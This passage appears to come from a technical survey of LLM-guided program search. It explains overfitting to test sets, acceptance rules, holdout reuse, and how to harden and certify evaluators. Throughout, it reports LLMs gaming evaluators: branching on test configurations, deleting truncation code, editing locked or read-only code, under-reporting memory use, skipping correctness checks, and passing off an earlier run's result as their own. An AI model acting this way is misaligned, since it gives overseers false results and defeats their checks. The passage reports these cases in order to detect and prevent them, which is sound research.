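Li then tested the temperature formula on searches with LLMs, mostly for bin-packing rules. The LLM first modified programs for 100 steps without selection, to show what quality mutation alone produces. Li used this and the measured noise to predict how good the programs from a search with repeated scoring would be, and registered the predictions before running the searches. Li also registered hypotheses for later tests.

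| Registered prediction or test | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger minibatches lead to better programs | Held in six of seven settings |
| The formula gives the quality reached after 150 steps | Failed on bin packing: 62–88% of the predicted gain when the LLM edited programs, 109–119% when it wrote new ones |
| The search falls further short when children resemble their parents more | Direction confirmed in two new settings; size uncertain |
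| If slow progress explains the shortfall, searches that start from a very good program should stay near the predicted level | They fell below it in all four cases |
| Programs chosen by an earlier search lose more quality than equally good unselected ones | Inconclusive over the first 50 steps; narrowly held after 300 |
| The link with parent–child resemblance also applies to searches for prompts | Failed: the direction was reversed |

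The benefit of larger minibatches is only weak evidence for the formula, because any theory in which less noise improves selection predicts the same benefit. The formula's specific predictions were too unreliable for planning a search. Searches from different starting programs had also not reached a common level after 300 steps, so the tests did not show whether the formula describes much longer searches.

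An earlier, unregistered run compared stored scores with repeated scoring. With one instance per minibatch, the stored score overstated true quality by 0.0151, three times the improvement from using 64 instances instead. Unlike in the simulation, stored scores did not lead to better programs within 400 evaluations. This may be because repeated scoring tested parent and child on the same instances, so a hard instance lowered both scores. That roughly halved the noise in the comparison, and a search with stored scores would need about 3.5 times as many instances to match that noise level.

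### Overfitting to a fixed test set

If a search uses the same test instances throughout, rescoring a program repeats the same error. A program that happens to suit those instances keeps its advantage, and so do descendants that inherit the feature responsible for it.

Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem long before LLM-guided search. Their systems alter a faulty program until it passes its test suite. A patch that passes is called *plausible*, but it may be wrong for inputs the suite does not cover. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues, who found that 92% to 98% of the plausible patches from three repair techniques were wrong. One of the three, GenProg, used genetic programming, and many of its patches deleted the code that caused a test to fail. In a 2018 study of C programs, 73% to 81% of the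 patches were wrong.

These figures are close to those in the earlier base-rate example, where 98% of the candidates that passed the proxy were invalid. *ComPass* (2026), which describes a method for detecting wrong patches, still calls this problem a significant challenge because developers have to inspect plausible patches by hand.

A search can also adapt to a test set without seeing its contents. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, shows that the search only needs to learn which of two programs scored higher. Suppose there are 12 equally common types of instance, and the test set is a random sample of 48 instances. By chance, some types will appear more often than others. A neutral program scores 50 out of 100 on every instance. Another scores 100 on type 1, 0 on type 2 and 50 on everything else, so it beats the neutral program only if type 1 is more common in the test set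 than type 2.

Six such comparisons cover all 12 types. The search can then build a program that scores 100 on the more common type in each pair and 0 on the other. Such programs gained about 14 points on the test set in Gallego's simulation, but their average on new instances is still 50.

Gallego also proves an upper limit on such inflation. Ten yes-or-no results can form at most 1,024 sequences. Once the search's random choices are fixed, every program it could propose therefore belongs to a list of fewer than 2,048, and the list does not depend on which instances are in the test set.

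For each program on the list, *Hoeffding's inequality* applies. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the probability that a program's average on N independent instances exceeds its true average by more than r is at most e^(−2Nr²). The union bound extends this to the whole list. After k yes-or-no results, the inflation is therefore at most

r = √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, limiting it to 0.1 after ten results takes about 530 instances. If each of the ten rounds instead returns three scores at full computer precision, the formula requires about 67,000, because so many more sequences of answers are possible. With only three instances, r is 1.33 even for yes-or-no results, which is more than the whole scale and guarantees nothing.

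### Programs that branch on the test configuration

LLMs write programs of this kind without being told to. Gallego had three LLMs (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up programs for a graphics processor on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. Each search lasted 10 to 15 rounds and kept a new version only if it was correct and scored higher on a few test configurations, such as particular problem sizes. Gallego then measured the final program on a configuration the search had not used.

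In 53 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the test configurations. In 16 of them (30%), the gain did not carry over to the new configuration. The table gives five examples, with speeds relative to the starting program.

| Task | Test configurations | New configuration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, a step in cryptographic proofs | 8.14× | 0.90× | Special code for degree 2, the only degree tested |
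| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | 2.95× | 0.23× | Fast code for the tested sizes and a very slow method for others |
| Multiplication in a finite field | 2.10× | 0.34× | A routine that used too much fast memory when called more often |
| Checking table lookups | 36.5× | Wrong answers | A wrong constant in code that no test had run |
| Sorting numbers into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× | A method suited to evenly spread data |

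Gallego calls it *fingerprinting* when a program's behaviour depends on which configuration it is running. This was the cause in nine of the 16 cases, where the new configuration ran on correct but neglected code. Two programs gave wrong answers on untested configurations, and three relied on statistical features of the test data. The remaining two cases were not really overfitting, because the new configuration was already close to the hardware's limit and left almost nothing to gain.

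Instructions did not prevent fingerprinting. The sumcheck task forbade hard-coded configuration values, so the winning program read the degree at runtime and branched on it.

Fingerprinting can also hide overfitting from the final test. Three task descriptions accidentally named the configuration reserved for that test, and some programs contained special code for it. Those programs passed, so the 30% figure does not include them. When Gallego repeated these tasks with and without the disclosure, one LLM's program ran at 2.31 times the starting speed on the reserved configuration with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it.

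It is better to draw the final configuration from a very large range than from a short list of standard values, because an LLM can write a branch for each value on the list even if the choice is secret. A program with branches for 100 specific sizes has at most a 0.1% chance of covering a size drawn uniformly from 100,000 possibilities. Two of the fingerprinted programs did poorly on the final test because their fast code was for powers of two and the test used sizes of 192 and 1,536. Random sizes do not protect against a program that branches on a range, such as all sizes above 10,000, or one that suits only evenly spread data, so the final test should also vary the data.

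The experiments used one type of chip and ran only one search for most combinations of task and LLM, so the 30% figure is a rough estimate. An LLM judged the causes, and a second LLM that had not seen its judgments agreed in 15 of 21 cases.

### Stricter rules for accepting changes

Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The change will appear to improve accuracy about 16% of the time, by an average of 2.6 points in those cases. Requiring stronger evidence before replacing the current program seems like an obvious remedy.

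Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how large an apparent gain should be before a search accepts it. If the true effects of changes average μ with standard deviation s, and independent measurement errors have standard deviation e, the best threshold for a single decision is −μe²/s². If changes lower accuracy by 5 points on average, with s = 5 and e = 10, the search should accept only apparent gains of more than 20 points.

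They tested several acceptance rules on LLMs that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for a task. Each round produced four new versions. The *greedy* rule accepted the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. The stricter rules were:

- *McNemar's test*, which looks only at the items that one version answers correctly and the other does not, and requires a statistically significant advantage;
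- *select-then-confirm*, which picks the best version on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half;
- a *Bayes gate*, which estimates the true gain using results from a pilot study and accepts a version only if both the estimated and the measured gains are positive.

In the preregistered study, none of these rules reliably beat the greedy rule over a whole run. With 16 test items, the Bayes gate finished 2.1 points lower on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, although both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test rejected so many useful changes on a question-classification task that it lost 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another. The greedy rule may be stricter than it looks because, when the test set is reused, the next version has to beat any lucky score the current version got.

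Larger test sets made the reported scores much more accurate. With 16 items, the greedy search's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 items it had not used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also produced better instructions for question classification, but not for mathematics problems. A predicted loss of accuracy on a banking task did not occur.

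A small test set can still be a reasonable choice for the search itself. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that evolves prompts, on question classification. With 16 test items, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2. With 256 items, its scores were much more accurate, but the real gain was about the same. The smaller set let GEPA make ten times as many attempts at the same total cost.

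The reported gain then needs a separate check. In the searches with 16 items, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This check took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search. Detecting a gain of only a few points would take several hundred unused items. These experiments evolved instructions rather than programs, but the errors arise in the same way in program search.

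### Testing the finalists on fresh instances

People can test some claims only on samples, such as how well a bin-packing rule performs or how fast a program runs. The final test then has to be separate from the search:

1. State the claim, including the distribution of instances, the score and, for running times, the machine.
2. Freeze the finalists, so that nobody changes their code or settings afterwards.
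3. Draw *fresh* instances, which have had no influence on the search or on the choice of finalists.
4. Run every finalist on them once, and report the results with a margin of error that allows for the number of finalists.

Suppose there are 10 finalists and 2,000 fresh instances, and scores lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one finalist's average is off by more than t in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of instances. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to any of K finalists is at most 2Ke^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

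t = √( ln(2K/0.05) / (2n) ) = √( ln 400 / 4,000 ) ≈ 0.039.

With 95% confidence, all ten averages are therefore within 0.039 of the true values. The finalists can share the 2,000 instances, because the union bound does not require their errors to be independent. People can also choose the winner after seeing the results, because the margin covers all ten finalists. If the winner scores 0.81, its true average is at least 0.77.

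Adding finalists widens the margin only from 0.030 for one finalist to 0.051 for 1,000, but each finalist has to run on all 2,000 instances. Halving the margin takes four times as many instances.

Separate margins of error are often too wide to show which of two finalists is better, so it is better to calculate the difference between their scores on each instance. If the finalists average 0.81 and 0.79 and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.002, so a gap of 0.02 is very unlikely to be chance. This relies on a normal approximation, which can fail if a few rare instances produce very large differences.

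The 2,000 instances also have to be independent draws from the distribution named in the claim. Running a program 2,000 times on three problem sizes gives precise averages for those sizes but little evidence about other sizes. Fresh instances from an artificial generator support claims only about that generator, so a claim about a company's real workloads needs a sample of those workloads.

Running times have no upper limit, so one extremely slow instance can greatly change the average. One can instead report the share of instances solved within a time limit, or the share on which the new program is faster than the old one. If a single frozen program is faster on 1,800 of 2,000 fresh instances, then by Hoeffding's inequality we can be 95% confident that it is faster on at least 87% of instances from that distribution. Each timing should also come from several runs. Gallego took the median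 of ten runs, repeated this three times and used the middle result.

If a finalist does badly and someone changes it in response, the old test instances are no longer fresh for the new version, so it needs a new set. Getting one is easy when a generator can produce more instances, but difficult when they come from a limited supply, such as a company's past workloads.

### Reusing a holdout set

A *holdout set* contains instances that the search does not use for its ordinary scores. If people check the leading program against this set every day and adjust the search accordingly, the search gradually overfits to it too. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents methods that allow many such checks by limiting how much each one reveals about the set.

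Their *Thresholdout* method compares a program's average score on the search's own instances with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. (According to the paper's introduction, it returns the noisy average from the search's own instances, but that would be useless because the search already has this number.) The noise limits each holdout instance's influence on the answers, so the search can't easily adapt to individual instances.

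Another of their methods, *SparseValidate*, gives only yes-or-no answers and works well when nearly all of them are the same. Suppose a search checks up to 1,000 times whether its leading program's average on 2,000 holdout instances is close to its search score, and people retire the holdout set after the fifth "no". If all 1,000 answers could be either yes or no, there would be about 2^1,000 programs that the search might check. With at most five "no" answers, there are only about 8 trillion. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, as before, the largest possible overstatement at 95% confidence falls from 0.42 to 0.09.

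Thresholdout has a similar limit. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that reveal overfitting can grow only with the square of its size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out this restriction and proposes a different method for confirming results before publication. The restriction matters for program search because selecting on a proxy tends to put overfitted candidates at the top, and each one that Thresholdout detects counts toward the smaller limit.

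The guarantees can also be weak in practice. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives an explicit error bound for Thresholdout. If the method treats averages within 0.02 as close, the bound at 95% confidence is at least 0.09, even with a very large holdout set. A reusable holdout is therefore most useful during a search, for example to decide when to stop or replace the proxy. For the final claim about a single frozen program, 2,000 fresh instances limit the overstatement to 0.027.

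## How programs exploit errors in an evaluator, and how to close them

Fresh instances correct a score that is too high by chance. They don't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing, because it makes the same mistake on new instances as on old ones. An *exploit* is a candidate that gets a high score through such an error instead of doing what the specification asks. Many researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require any intent to cheat, or even an LLM, as GenProg's code-deleting patches showed. (Special code for the tested configurations is a different problem, because fresh configurations can expose it.)

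### A gap between grid points

Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at every multiple of 0.01. The function

f(x) = (x − 0.005)² − 0.000001

passes. Its lowest values on the grid are at 0 and 0.01, where it equals 0.000024. Yet it is negative between 0.004 and 0.006.

Running the test again checks the same 101 points. A grid ten times as fine includes 0.005 and rejects this function, but it accepts (x − 0.0005)² − 0.00000001, which is negative between 0.0004 and 0.0006. Random points work somewhat better. The negative stretch of f is 0.002 wide, so 1,000 random points miss it about 14% of the time, and they miss narrower stretches more often.

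Few functions that people write for other purposes have such a dip, but a search can easily produce many. If the score rewards a low average value, a function can improve its score by dropping far below zero between the grid points, so selection favours the functions that break the rule most.

A sound evaluator has to cover the points in between. One way is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x is between 0 and 0.01, then x − 0.005 is between −0.005 and 0.005, and its square is between 0 and 0.000025. So f(x) is between −0.000001 and 0.000024. This range includes negative numbers, so the evaluator rejects f. If the last term were +0.000001, the range would be 0.000001 to 0.000026, and the function would pass on this interval and on the other 99.

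The calculated range can also be too wide. If the same valid function is written as x² − 0.01x + 0.000026, its calculated range is −0.000074 to 0.000126, and the evaluator rejects the function unless it splits the interval into smaller pieces. Such false negatives waste time but never cause the evaluator to certify a wrong function.

### Approximate constraints and unreliable judges

Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit set-ups that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. Even if a model wrongly approves only one bad answer in 1,000, a search that submits 5,000 bad answers will get about five approved, and their descendants may then fill the population. Asking the model again does not help if a certain phrase misleads it every time.

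Programs can exploit a rounding tolerance just as they can exploit a gap in a grid. In the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square, the score is the sum of the radii. If the evaluator ignores overlaps of up to 0.00001, the search will tend to use the full allowance. Shrinking every radius by 0.00001 removes the overlaps but lowers the score by 0.00026. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) lists scores of 2.6358 for AlphaEvolve and 2.63599 for its own system, Vesper, and the difference between them is smaller than 0.00026. An evaluator can avoid the problem by shrinking the circles before it adds up the radii.

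### Values that a candidate reports about itself

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, but this did not prevent exploits. One participant told interviewers about a candidate that created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Python gets an object's length by running code that belongs to the object, so a list of 10 points can return a length of 1,000. The evaluation function therefore relied on code that the candidate had supplied.

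Dwivedula and colleagues had a similar problem in their first attempt to evolve rules for managing a cache. Each rule stores bookkeeping data for every object, and this data also takes up space in the cache. The simulator used the size that each rule reported for this data instead of measuring it. Several rules, including the best one, reported 16 bytes per object while using up to 40.

Suppose a cache has 14,000 bytes and each object takes up 100 bytes. With 40 bytes of bookkeeping data per object, 100 objects fit. A rule that reports only 16 bytes of bookkeeping data per object can store 120, so the cache will more often contain what a user requests. If the objects were 4,096 bytes each, the rule could store only about 0.6% more of them.

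After 50 iterations, the evaluator showed improvements of 3% to 5.1% over "first in, first out", a simple rule that removes the oldest object. The exploit accounted for only part of this. When the researchers corrected the rules by hand, the best one still beat the simple rule by 1.2% to 13.66%. (The first range seems to cover different rules and the second different workloads, so comparing them does not show how much the exploit contributed.)

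### Missing checks and unprotected code

When an LLM reads a long text, it stores data about every token in memory. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for deciding which tokens' data to keep. They scored each rule by the LLM's performance on a set of tasks after the rule had discarded the other tokens' data. In a test that required discarding 88% of the tokens, two evolved rules scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the LLM with all of its data.

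The researchers found this suspicious and discovered that the two rules had discarded nothing. In the original code, a library function moved the k best token numbers to the end of the list, and the code then kept only the last k. The LLM had deleted the few characters that truncated the list, so the rules returned all of it, and the evaluator never checked its length. With the truncation restored, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the best rule from the project's other searches.

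The 95.6 score came from the full benchmark, while the search had used only a fraction of it. The extra tasks did not reveal the error because they ran through the same code, which kept whatever tokens the rule returned.

In a later, longer run, comments in the program marked the selection step as locked. But OpenEvolve, the open-source search system the researchers used, did not reject edits to locked code, and its standard prompt did not explain the markers to the LLM. At iteration 1,073, the leading rule scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 that the project's best rule scored under the same conditions. By iteration 1,264, a rule with the same deletion, now in the locked code, had taken the lead with 95.6. The search did not keep the earlier rule, but the researchers were still able to report it as the run's result.

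Sometimes the correctness check does not run at all. In February 2025, Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves programs for graphics processors, could make them 10 to 100 times faster. Outside testers could not confirm the gains. The company admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). A Twitter user had noticed this by examining some of the programs (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). The company also said that the system could exploit errors in the benchmark's tasks, and that the company had since improved its evaluation code (statement reposted on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*).

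A memory exploit can arise from leftover data. An evaluator might calculate the correct answer, release the memory and then run the candidate. If the candidate's output happens to use the same memory, a program that does nothing may appear to return the correct answer very quickly. The evaluator can prevent this by filling the output memory with meaningless values before the candidate runs and calculating the correct answer only after it finishes.

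### Hardening the evaluator before the search

The evaluator should check that an output is valid before it calculates a score. In Poudel and colleagues' improved evaluator, a rule that selects individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats and no positions outside the text. If the rule has to discard 88% of a 4,096-token text, for example, it must return 491 tokens. A rule that breaks these requirements counts as invalid, however well the LLM performs. Partial credit is useful for constraints that are hard to satisfy, but it isn't needed here because any rule can return the right number of tokens.

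An evaluator can prevent tricks with unusual data types by having the candidate write its answer to a text file in a fixed format, which a separate program then reads and scores. The file contains no code that could redefine the answer's length, so the scoring program counts the points actually written there.

The evaluator should also measure running time, memory use and anything else that affects the score, instead of relying on figures that the candidate reports. In Dwivedula and colleagues' final design, the LLM writes only a function that rates each object in the cache. Trusted code collects and stores the statistics that the function uses, and removes the object with the lowest rating.

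Restricting the LLM too much can leave the search little room for improvement. In one experiment, an existing rule picked eight objects in the cache, and the evolved function could only choose which of them to remove. When the existing rule was "least recently used", the best evolved version beat "first in, first out" by 0.05% to 7.76%, compared with 0.04% to 7.53% for the existing rule alone. The final design left more room, and some of its rules had up to half as many cache misses as the rules they were compared with.

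Each candidate should run in its own process, without access to the network, the correct answers or data from earlier runs. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that resisting such exploits is particularly difficult when a model can run code or use the internet. In Yu, Miculicich and colleagues' *Harmony Harness* (2026), an agent writes code that has to withstand an attack the agent cannot see while working.

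The scoring code and the simulator's records must be read-only for the candidate. After their first attempt, Dwivedula and colleagues let a coding agent inspect and edit the simulator's files. None of the agent's ten rules under-reported memory use, but four overwrote data they were only supposed to read. Vesper gives every coding agent its own copy of a repository that initially contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code. This stops agents from overwriting one another's work, but it doesn't stop an agent from editing the scoring code in its own copy. The final score should therefore come from a clean copy that agents can't change.

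Software has to enforce these limits, because a comment in the code doesn't. Poudel and colleagues estimate that about ten lines of code would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the permitted part. They also suggest adding a sentence to the prompt explaining the limit, so the LLM wastes fewer attempts.

Before starting a search, it helps to test the evaluator on a few deliberately bad programs, such as one that returns nothing, one that always returns the same answer and one that returns its input unchanged. A rule that kept every token would have exposed the missing length check in minutes.

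### Finding and removing exploits during the search

A sudden jump in the best score is a good reason to inspect a candidate, especially if the new score is close to what should be the upper limit, like the 95.6 in the token experiment. Calculating a limit in advance is better still. In the circle-packing problem, the areas of the 26 circles add up to at most 1, so their radii add up to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88, and any higher score must be an error.

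Small exploits are harder to notice because an improvement of a few percent, like that of the first cache rules, looks plausible. Dwivedula and colleagues found the under-reporting only by reading the code. Someone should therefore inspect the leading candidates regularly, even if the score is rising slowly.

A second evaluator can check each new top-scoring candidate. It can be much slower than the first because it runs rarely, but it should use a different method and share as little code as possible. For the function that has to be positive, the first evaluator could use a grid and the second interval arithmetic. For a cache rule, the second could measure the memory of the running program. The two may still miss different errors, as tests and an LLM's review did with the evolved MAX-k-CUT verifiers.

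Fixing the evaluator is not enough if the exploit already has offspring. If the search keeps stored scores, no valid rule can outrank one with a false score of 95.6, and the LLM's prompts will continue to include the exploit as an example of a good program. In a system like FunSearch, restarts could soon spread an exploit to every island.

After correcting the evaluator, the researchers should remove the exploit and all its descendants from the population and from the examples in the prompt. They can rescore the descendants and readmit any that are valid, since a later edit may have removed the fault. The other candidates need new scores too, because scores from the old and new evaluators are not comparable. If most of the population descends from the exploit, restarting from a copy saved before the exploit appeared may be easier. The exploit is worth keeping as a test case that every future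 version of the evaluator has to reject.

### Detecting exploits automatically

Reading thousands of programs by hand takes too long, so Vesper has a second LLM agent read each candidate's code after scoring and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged candidates can't become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the 26-circle problem with a stronger and a weaker LLM, using the weaker one as the detector in both cases. Each search had a budget of 40 million tokens, and each row of the table covers two runs. For the runs without a detector, the researchers excluded scores above 3 afterwards to find the best valid packing.

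| LLM writing the programs | Detector | Candidates per run | Flagged | Highest score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | Over 10^10 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

The stronger LLM clearly produced exploits, because a score above 10 billion is impossible. When its agents could also look up the results of earlier attempts, the detector flagged 16.6% of the candidates. Poudel and colleagues expect stronger LLMs to be more likely to respect limits that software does not enforce, but they did not test this. Vesper's results suggest the opposite, although two models and two runs are too few to settle the question.

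Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the detector improved the results of the stronger LLM, but the table does not show this. The best valid score was the same with and without it, and when agents could look up earlier attempts, the score was slightly lower with the detector (2.63110 compared with 2.63599). Reviewing candidates uses tokens, so each run produced fewer candidates. The paper gives no error rate for the detector, so some flagged programs may have been valid and some exploits may have gone undetected.

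For this problem, excluding impossible scores was just as effective and took almost no computation, but it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7, which is below the limit but higher than any known packing. Checking that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap would catch that exploit too, if the candidate could not interfere with the check. An LLM detector is more useful where no such check exists, and its verdicts are best treated as a reason to look closer.

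AlphaEvolve's interface has a critique agent that checks the evaluation function for weaknesses the developers have seen before, prior to the start of the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that users found the agent helpful, but that exploits still often appeared once the search was running. One user said that experiments that seemed to be doing well were often cheating. The developers describe several of their AI-based aids as simple first versions and say there is limited evidence that they work.

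### Telling an exploit from a surprising solution

A strange program or an unexpectedly high score is not necessarily an exploit. FunSearch's record cap set was a rare result, but checking its vectors shows that it is valid. Saving a candidate's output and testing it against the written specification, using separate code that the candidate can't influence, can distinguish a valid result from an exploit. If the check is complete, an output that passes is valid even if the program looks odd.

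When the claim is about performance and no complete check exists, it helps to find out which part of the program produces the gain. Removing or repairing a suspicious part and measuring again may show this, as it did when the two token rules' scores fell from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0. A large drop does not prove an exploit, because removing the best idea from a valid program also lowers its score. The part is an exploit only if the specification forbids what it does. The token rules had to discard 88% of the tokens, and keeping all of them broke that requirement.

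The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve rarely read whole programs, some of which had more than 1,000 lines. They looked at the objects the programs constructed, often as pictures, and checked whether an improvement was larger than rounding errors could explain. Some let an experiment continue after a promising result to see if it would find a simpler solution that was easier to understand and check.

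A candidate can meet the specification and still be useless. If the specification says only that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A second evaluator built from the same specification would accept this program too. The mistake is in the specification, which should also require the output to contain the same entries as the input, each the same number of times.

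## Turning a surviving program into a claim that others can check

An evolutionary search can run for days, and a second run would probably produce a different program. People who want to check a result therefore need something they can verify without repeating the search. For claims that can be proved, the following procedure produces it:

1. Freeze the candidate. Save the exact code and its exact output, so that nobody can change one after checking the other.
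2. Write down the claim and its assumptions, in terms exact enough for a counterexample to refute them.
3. Extract the object that proves the claim, such as a packing or a graph. If the claim concerns the program's behaviour, extract a certificate instead.
4. Remove every tolerance. Convert the output to whole numbers or fractions, and adjust it until it meets each condition exactly.
5. Check the result with code that shares nothing with the search, not even helper functions or data files.
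6. Publish the data, the checker and the claim together, along with everything that the check takes for granted.

For mathematical objects, the program itself drops out at step 3, because a packing is valid or invalid whatever code found it.

### Removing the tolerance from a packing

Suppose a search has to place two equal circles in opposite corners of a unit square, each touching two sides, with the largest possible radius r. The centres are at (r, r) and (1 − r, 1 − r), so the distance between them is √2(1 − 2r). The circles do not overlap if this distance is at least 2r.

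The search returns r = 0.2928934. The centres are then 0.5857859 apart, but they should be at least 0.5857868 apart. The circles overlap by about 0.0000009, which an evaluator with a tolerance of 0.000001 accepts. But two circles of this radius do not fit, because the largest possible radius is 1 − √2/2, or about 0.29289322.

To get a true claim, we lower r to 0.2928932 and multiply every length by 10 million, which turns them all into whole numbers. The radius becomes 2,928,932, and the centres differ by 10,000,000 − 2 × 2,928,932 = 4,142,136 in each direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the circles do not overlap if

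2 × 4,142,136² ≥ (2 × 2,928,932)²,

or, after dividing by 2, if 4,142,136² ≥ 2 × 2,928,932². The left side is 17,157,290,642,496 and the right side is 17,157,285,321,248, so the packing is valid. Squaring both sides avoids the square root, and anyone can repeat the calculation on paper. With the original radius, the left side would be smaller than the right by about 51 million.

With many circles, the simplest method is to keep the centres fixed and subtract the tolerance from every radius. Converting the result to fractions adds no error, because every ordinary floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two.

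Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, followed much of this procedure on a home computer. An LLM repeatedly rewrote a program that packs circles of different sizes into a unit square, with the sum of the radii as the score. A checker that shared no code with the packing program allowed no overlap, recalculated the sum, and shrank the circles slightly to remove rounding errors. The LLM calls cost $27.72. Sander reports that Packomania, a website that has collected the best known packings since 1998, accepted ten of the results as new records. For 101 circles, the sum rose from 5.163845 to 5.289154.

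Anyone with the coordinates can confirm these packings, but they are weak evidence for the power of evolutionary search. The simple starting program had already beaten all ten records before the LLM changed anything, and the LLM's changes raised the total score over 12 packing problems by about 1%. The old records were also easy to beat. The record for 102 circles was 5.055187, lower than the record for 101, so adding a tiny circle to any gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it.

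A valid certificate does not show that the search found the object. In a pilot run of their docking project, Jain and colleagues let a coding agent propose the designs. The agent found an earlier run's winning design in the project's files and submitted it as its own. When the researchers hid the files and repeated the search from the same random seed, the result was 2.6 times worse. If a paper reports both a new object and a better search method, the certificate supports only the claim about the object.

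### What different referees cost

The choice of referee depends mostly on the form of the claim.

| Referee | Claims it can settle | Cost | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive enumeration | Claims with finitely many cases | Proportional to the number of cases: 65,536 for a 16-wire sorting network, about 275 billion for a 19-vertex MAX-4-CUT gadget | The loop, and the argument that these cases are enough |
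| Exact arithmetic with whole numbers or fractions | An explicit object satisfies certain equations and inequalities | Often milliseconds, but the numbers can become very long | The formulas and the arithmetic library |
| Interval arithmetic | Strict inequalities over continuous ranges, or with functions such as sine | Rises as the margin shrinks | The library's rounding, and the division into pieces |
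| Program-equivalence checking | A new program computes the same results as an old one | From a moment to longer than anyone can wait | The checker, its model of the processor, and the old program |
| Proof assistant | Almost any claim with a formal statement and a known proof | Usually fast to check, often slow to write | The proof-checking core, the axioms and the formal statement |

Interval arithmetic cannot confirm that two quantities are exactly equal. If the two circles have a radius of exactly 1 − √2/2, they touch, so the calculated range for the gap between them will include negative numbers however many digits the computer uses. One can prove the equality by algebra or settle for a slightly smaller radius.

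Ordinary floating-point numbers cannot certify a very small improvement. Li and colleagues, whose LLM agents refined proofs written in Lean, improved an upper bound on Grothendieck's constant by 10^−17. (This constant measures how far the answer to an easier version of certain optimization problems can exceed the true answer.) The old bound was about 1.78221, and double-precision numbers of that size are about 2.2 × 10^−16 apart, so a program that subtracted 10^−17 from the old bound would get the same number back. The researchers therefore used Arb, an interval arithmetic library that can compute with as many digits as a problem needs. Others have since lowered the bound to 1.7799.

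When there are few possible inputs, a computer can check that two programs are equivalent by comparing them on every input. Suppose an old program averages two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and rounds down, and a search proposes the formula `(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)`. Here `&` keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, `^` keeps those that are 1 in exactly one of them, and `>> 1` halves a number and drops any remainder. A computer can quickly compare the formula with the old program on all 65,536 pairs. For 64-bit numbers there are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs, too many to try, so the check needs a proof. A short proof uses the identity a + b = 2(a & b) + (a ^ b), which always holds because a 1 in the same position in both numbers counts twice in their sum.

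Equivalence checking takes the old program as the specification, including its bugs. If the old program computes an average by storing a + b in eight bits, 200 + 100 wraps around to 44, and the result is 22. The new formula correctly gives 150, so a perfect equivalence checker would reject it. This risk was small in CryptOpt, where the original code came from a formally verified compiler.

### Candidates that carry their own witness

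Some properties are hard to compute but easy to confirm with the right piece of evidence, or *witness*. A search can use this by making the witness part of each candidate.

Nagda and colleagues did so when they scored each graph together with one way of splitting its vertices. They used the same idea for *independent sets*, which are groups of vertices with no edges between them. One candidate pairs a graph of 163 vertices, each with four edges, with an independent set of 74 vertices. There are about 4 × 10^47 ways to choose 74 vertices out of 163, far too many to try. Checking that the given set is independent takes one pass through the graph's roughly 326 edges.

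The graph also had to be a *Ramanujan graph*, which roughly means that its edges are spread as evenly as those of a random graph. The exact condition is on the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is the number of edges between vertices i and j. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ such that Av = λv for some nonzero vector v. With four edges per vertex, the largest eigenvalue is 4, and all the others have to lie between −2√3 and 2√3, or about ±3.464.

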